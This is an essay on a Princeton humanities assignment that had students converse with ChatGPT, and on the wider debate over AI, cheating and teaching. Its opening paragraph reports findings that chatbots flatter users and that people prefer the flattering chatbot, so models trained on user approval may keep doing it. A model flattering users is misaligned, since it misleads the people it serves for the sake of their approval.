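Other results suggest that the pull is weaker than Burnett fears. After the British Columbia trial ended, students who had texted a person were more likely to continue than students who had chatted with Sam, and Wenger's participants usually preferred a human reply when given the choice. The best evidence for Burnett's view is that people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they were about 13 percent more likely to return to the flattering chatbot, and that developers train models partly on what users like. Cheng and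 colleagues therefore doubt that market forces alone will correct the flattery.

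## What does the exercise show about teaching the humanities?

When the class met after the assignment, a student named Diego said he felt "more and more hopeless", because he couldn't see what to do with his life if a machine could do everything he could, only faster and with more knowledge. Some of the others nodded. Julia, a senior in the history department, said she had felt the same way until she remembered what the class had read about Immanuel Kant's idea of the sublime.

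Kant, an eighteenth-century German philosopher, used the word "sublime" for the mixture of distress and pleasure people feel when something seems too big or too powerful for them. Nobody can take in a huge mountain range at a glance, but reason can form the idea of something infinitely larger. A storm at sea could kill us, but it can't make us give up our principles. In both cases a person first feels small, then discovers in themselves a capacity that the mountains or the storm can't match.

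Julia described these two stages in her own words and applied them to AI. She called AI a tsunami but said, "It can't touch my me-ness." In The New Yorker, Burnett calls this "the right answer".

Julia's answer uses Kant well but changes his idea. Kant meant the capacity to reason, which he thought all rational beings share, and a chatbot that argues well at least looks like a competitor in reasoning. Julia replaced reason with what it is like to be her. No machine can compete with her for that, but neither can a classmate or a library, so we learn little about AI in particular from her answer.

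Kant also thought that we find a storm sublime only when we watch it from somewhere safe. Diego wasn't in that position, because he was worried about what work he would do, and being irreplaceable as a person doesn't get anyone a job. Burnett doesn't report whether Julia's answer helped Diego.

### From Julia's answer to the end of the monograph

Burnett goes on to draw much larger conclusions about the humanities. His argument runs roughly like this:

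1. Chatbots can now do much of the factual and analytical work that humanities scholars do.
2. They can also do students' reading and writing, and professors can't reliably tell. So teachers can no longer force students to do either.
3. Producing knowledge was never the real point of the humanities, though humanists have imitated the sciences for about seventy years. The point is to face questions such as how to live and how to die.
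4. People can answer those questions only by living, and no machine can do that for them.
5. So AI takes over the imitation science and returns us to ourselves. Teachers can only "give them work they want to do" and help students want to do it.

Burnett borrows a definition of education from the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak, the "non-coercive rearranging of desire".

The students' conversations give some support to the claim about what chatbots can do, since ChatGPT kept up with well-prepared students on difficult material. But Burnett also predicts that within five years it will make little sense for historians to write traditional monographs, because nobody will read them and machines will generate them endlessly. He bases this prediction mostly on his own experiences. Besides his NotebookLM test, he describes questioning ChatGPT about an illuminated manuscript during a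 scholarly talk on it and finding the exchange much better than the talk. A former student also trained a chatbot on about 100,000 words of Burnett's course material, and its answers were good enough to get his attention.

In all these cases a machine was explaining what scholars had already found out. But many monographs depend on documents that nobody had studied before. Burnett says that engineers have given the models "the total archive", but a great many papers are still in boxes, unscanned. AI may take over much of this research too as archives put more of their holdings online, but an exercise about well-known texts can't show how soon.

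What happened in the classroom counts against the claim that teachers can't make students read. Julia could answer Diego because she had done the reading for a course that Burnett advertises as harder than organic chemistry, "with more memorization". The AI Conversation exercise was compulsory too. Perhaps Julia would have read about Kant anyway, but the best moment in Burnett's story came from a fairly traditional arrangement in which a professor assigns hard texts and students have to read them.

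The claims about the purpose of the humanities are philosophical, and no assignment could confirm them. The papers moved Burnett deeply (he cried while reading Paolo's), but he had already held these views for a long time. He told Moses that the "production of knowledge" in the humanities had only ever seemed to him like a MacGuffin, the object in a film that everyone chases but that doesn't matter in itself.

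Even if nobody else can face death for us, one could still reject Burnett's conclusion, because he also needs some reason to think that a university course helps. Plenty of people who never took one have worked out how to live. It is also hard to separate the big questions from the factual scholarship that he is ready to hand over. Julia found comfort in an idea of Kant's that was available to her because scholars had edited, translated and explained what he wrote.

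### How much can one class show?

The excerpts had gone through two rounds of selection, and Burnett had no comparison group. If half the class had written ordinary essays on the same readings, he could have compared how well the two halves understood them. He also reports no follow-up, so Diego's despair and Julia's confidence may not have lasted.

The timing of the exercise matters too. According to The Daily Princetonian, more than half of the students who entered Princeton in 2024 said they had rarely or never used generative AI in the previous year, compared with 28 percent of those who entered in 2025. A professor who repeated the exercise now would have students who found a long talk with a chatbot ordinary, and might get duller papers.

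Students may also have written what they thought Burnett wanted, since he was open about his enthusiasm for these tools. Diego's comment about feeling crushed by the assignment is some reassurance, because a student trying to please Burnett probably wouldn't have said that.

The Daily Nous commenter's suspicion of cheating applies here too. Another commenter, Chen, thought most of the conversations were real but wasn't sure how brilliant the students' contributions were. Chen's doubt is harder to answer, because it applies even if nobody cheated. In the exchange with Julian that Burnett quotes at length, ChatGPT's reply is more than twice as long as the question. The question is the cleverer part there, but a reader simply impressed by four good pages could easily credit the student with what ChatGPT wrote.

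In Burnett's defense, he was writing an essay, not a study, and he says he may be wrong. A few good conversations are enough to show that students can do serious work with a chatbot. That was worth saying on a campus where students were too afraid to admit they had used one. But forecasts about the future of historical writing and general claims about what teachers can still require need evidence from more than one classroom.

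### Would it work outside Princeton?

Justin Weinberg, the philosopher who edits Daily Nous, found the students' work fascinating but was less impressed by the advice to give students work they want to do. He points out that philosophers have been trying to do this for as long as they have taught. He also doubts that Burnett's success would carry over elsewhere. Princeton's students are unusually able and motivated, and more than 99 percent of American undergraduates attend less elite institutions. Professors there may have 40 to 240 students in a lower-level course and two or three other courses to teach. Many of their students have jobs, many just want the degree, and all can turn to friends and entertainment on their phones.

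Princeton's students may not be as different as Weinberg thinks. Shibu (2026) reports in *Princeton University Had This Rule for 133 Years* that about 30 percent of the university's seniors admit to cheating. But this hardly helps Burnett, because if so many students cheat even at Princeton, it must be hard to make them want to do the work.

Jake Wright, who teaches philosophy at a public campus devoted to health sciences, replied to Weinberg in the comments. He teaches the equivalent of seven courses a year, with 35 students in each section of ethics and no philosophy majors. In ethics, his students write an "Apology" that sets out their own view of a flourishing life. In a course on abortion, they were preparing a gallery display. He also uses contract grading, in which students propose at the start of term the grade they want and the work they will do to earn it. These methods take more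 of his time, but he says the results are worth it and that students have much less reason to use AI.

Wright is another teacher reporting on his own classes, but his experience suggests that Burnett's advice can work without Princeton's advantages. It doesn't support the chatbot assignment. In the same discussion, Wright says philosophers should have nothing to do with large language models, which he considers immoral and harmful to students' skills. If his students became absorbed in their work without a chatbot, perhaps Burnett's students became absorbed because they had an interesting task and a lot of freedom, and the chatbot mattered less than Burnett thinks.

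Another commenter distinguishes cultivation, for students who have chosen to be there, from instruction, for students who often have no choice. In a required course, he argues, many students will produce whatever the teacher asks for in the easiest way they can, including by faking a conversation. He would grade work that students do in person, as math teachers did in response to calculators. He fears that if instruction disappeared, the humanities would go back to being a pastime for the elite. This is the strongest objection to Burnett's argument, because his advice offers very little to teachers whose students don't want to be there but still need to learn.

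Auguste Meyrat, an English teacher, thinks the exercise was a bad idea even at Princeton. In *The Humanities Will Survive AI, But Only If Teachers Let It*, an article for the Christian site The Stream, Meyrat (2025) argues that students learn to think by reading and writing, so they learn nothing when a chatbot does both. He compares the exercise to learning the guitar by playing Guitar Hero, a video game with a toy guitar. He considers the students' work plagiarism, and thinks the only difference between Burnett's class and others full of AI-written essays is that Burnett requires it.

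Some of Meyrat's criticism is unfair. Plagiarists pass off other people's words as their own, whereas these papers were supposed to show who had said what. He also suspects that the course was an easy A, which seems unlikely given the 900 pages of reading and a concluding paper. But he thinks students would have learned more from a short essay or a quiz in class, and nothing in Burnett's essay disproves this.

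In fitzyhistory's *Can the Humanities Survive Artificial Intelligence?*, Stephen Fitzpatrick praises the exercise and complains that schools are fixated on cheating, but he shares some of Weinberg's worry. He writes that such assignments need real preparation, that most teachers aren't ready to provide it, and that AI could widen the gap between well-taught students and everyone else.

Benjamin Breen, the historian who writes Res Obscura, felt something like Burnett's excitement when he began building history games with AI. In one, the player is the young Darwin, collecting specimens on a Galápagos island. But Breen wants students to read Darwin first, and he would use the game alongside class discussion and an essay written in class. He doubts that students at an underfunded public high school would respond to Burnett's assignment as the Princeton students did.

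### Assignments that leave a better record

Smithson and Zweber, two philosophers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, were using almost the same assignment in 2023. *Reviving the Philosophical Dialogue with Large Language Models* (2024) describes how they asked students to argue with ChatGPT about ethical cases. In one case, a dying woman makes offensive remarks about Jewish people in front of a Jewish visitor, and her daughter has to decide whether to confront her.

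Students then cut the conversation to four pages, as Burnett's students did. But they could only delete sentences, not rewrite them, and at least a third of the text had to be their own. They also had to include a link to the unedited conversation so a teacher could see what they had left out. Under a suggested grading guide, students earn credit for replying to what the chatbot said and for noticing when it changes its position.

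The two philosophers graded about 500 of these dialogues in 2023 and suspected misconduct in only two. Over the same period they graded just over 300 papers and successfully prosecuted dozens of misconduct cases, most for forbidden use of AI. This is fairly good evidence that the dialogues discouraged cheating at a public university at the time.

Smithson and Zweber's argument that these conversations are hard to fake may not apply to Burnett's class, since his published instructions don't ask for a link to the chat. The argument is also becoming outdated. It relied partly on ChatGPT's inability to imitate a student, since it rarely asked for clarification or objected to a bad argument unless told to. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a determined student could now get a much more convincing fake. Smithson and Zweber also don't want to abolish the philosophy paper. A student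 writing a paper has no opponent to interrupt her, so she has to think of the objections herself.

A teacher who wants to know what the student thinks, apart from what the chatbot wrote, could borrow from Bonnie Sheehey's assignment for a philosophy course at Montana State University. In *PHL 353*, Sheehey asks for a dialogue of 1,000 to 1,200 words with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, a complete transcript, and a longer essay analyzing the conversation. The dialogue is worth 30 points out of 100, the analysis 40, and the writing 30. A student could have a chatbot write the analysis too, so it would be safer to have students write it in class.

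In the same spring as Burnett's course, Robby Ratan taught *Media, Mind, and Black Mirror*, a communication course at Stanford. Over several weeks, his students talked to a chatbot two or three times a week for about ten minutes and filled in a weekly survey, then wrote a report on their own responses. Such a record could show whether a reaction like Jordan's lasts past the third week, but not what students learned about the history of attention. To find that out, Burnett would need to compare his students with students who wrote essays.

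### What Burnett has said since

Burnett has since predicted that thousands of new schools will open outside the university system to explore what it means to be a person. He made the prediction in September 2025 on *A.I. School Is in Session*, an episode of the New York Times technology podcast Hard Fork.

Burnett gave his reasons to Moses in an interview published that same month. He said that college costs so much, and the job market is so harsh, that any sensible student has to think about the financial return. The new schools could take people of any age, and many would have no accreditation. He already helps run one and says he is "immensely hopeful".

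If attendance at these schools is voluntary, their teachers won't have to teach students who are only there to meet a requirement. But that leaves unwilling students out, which is what the commenter on Daily Nous feared.

Meanwhile, Princeton's faculty voted on May 11, 2026, to supervise exams, with one vote against. Students had taken exams without a supervisor since 1893 and had pledged to report any cheating they saw. Bonette (2026) writes in *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* that students and faculty had increasingly asked for the change because they thought cheating had become widespread. AI had made cheating easier, and small devices had made it harder for other students to notice. In a survey of 806 students that spring, 50.1 percent favored supervised exams and 44.9 percent opposed them.

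In *Style Wars*, a November essay for Public Seminar, Burnett (2026) describes the vote as one sign of how much teaching has changed. He writes that it is now hard to know whether students are learning anything "unless you stand next to them and watch them do ...", which he finds very inefficient. He is also enthusiastic about Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. He says it can sometimes pick out a single machine-written sentence in a paragraph of human prose.

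This is quite a change from 2025, when Burnett called professors' inability to detect AI writing "something of a gift" because it would force them to offer work that students wanted to do. If Pangram is as good as he says, professors are under less pressure to offer such work. They could also run it on the students' lines in an AI Conversation paper to check that a student wrote them. But Burnett gives only his impression of the program, and a professor would want to know how often it labels a student's own writing as AI-generated.

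Supervised exams also show that his claim about reading and writing was too strong. A teacher can still make students write by supervising them in a room, and can make them read by asking about the book there. Some of his colleagues had already started testing students in person. The Daily Princetonian reported in October 2025 that the historian Michael Brinley had replaced a required paper with a 15-minute oral exam, though students could choose to write a five-page paper instead. Andrew Cole had added an in-class exam to his literature seminar for the first time in 16 years.

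The two positions are partly compatible. Burnett's 2025 advice was about making humanities courses worth taking, while his 2026 essay is mostly about how a university can tell whether its students have learned to write or do math. A teacher could supervise the exam and still set work that students enjoy. But supervision is a form of coercion, and Burnett had said that only the non-coercive part of teaching was left.

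Burnett's own methods suggest a better way to combine the two. He told Moses that teaching should center on "actually doing things" together, as in the seminar with the insects and the poem. A teacher in that room can see who is working without policing them. Burnett could run the AI Conversation exercise this way too, with students talking to their chatbots in class and then arguing with one another about the replies.
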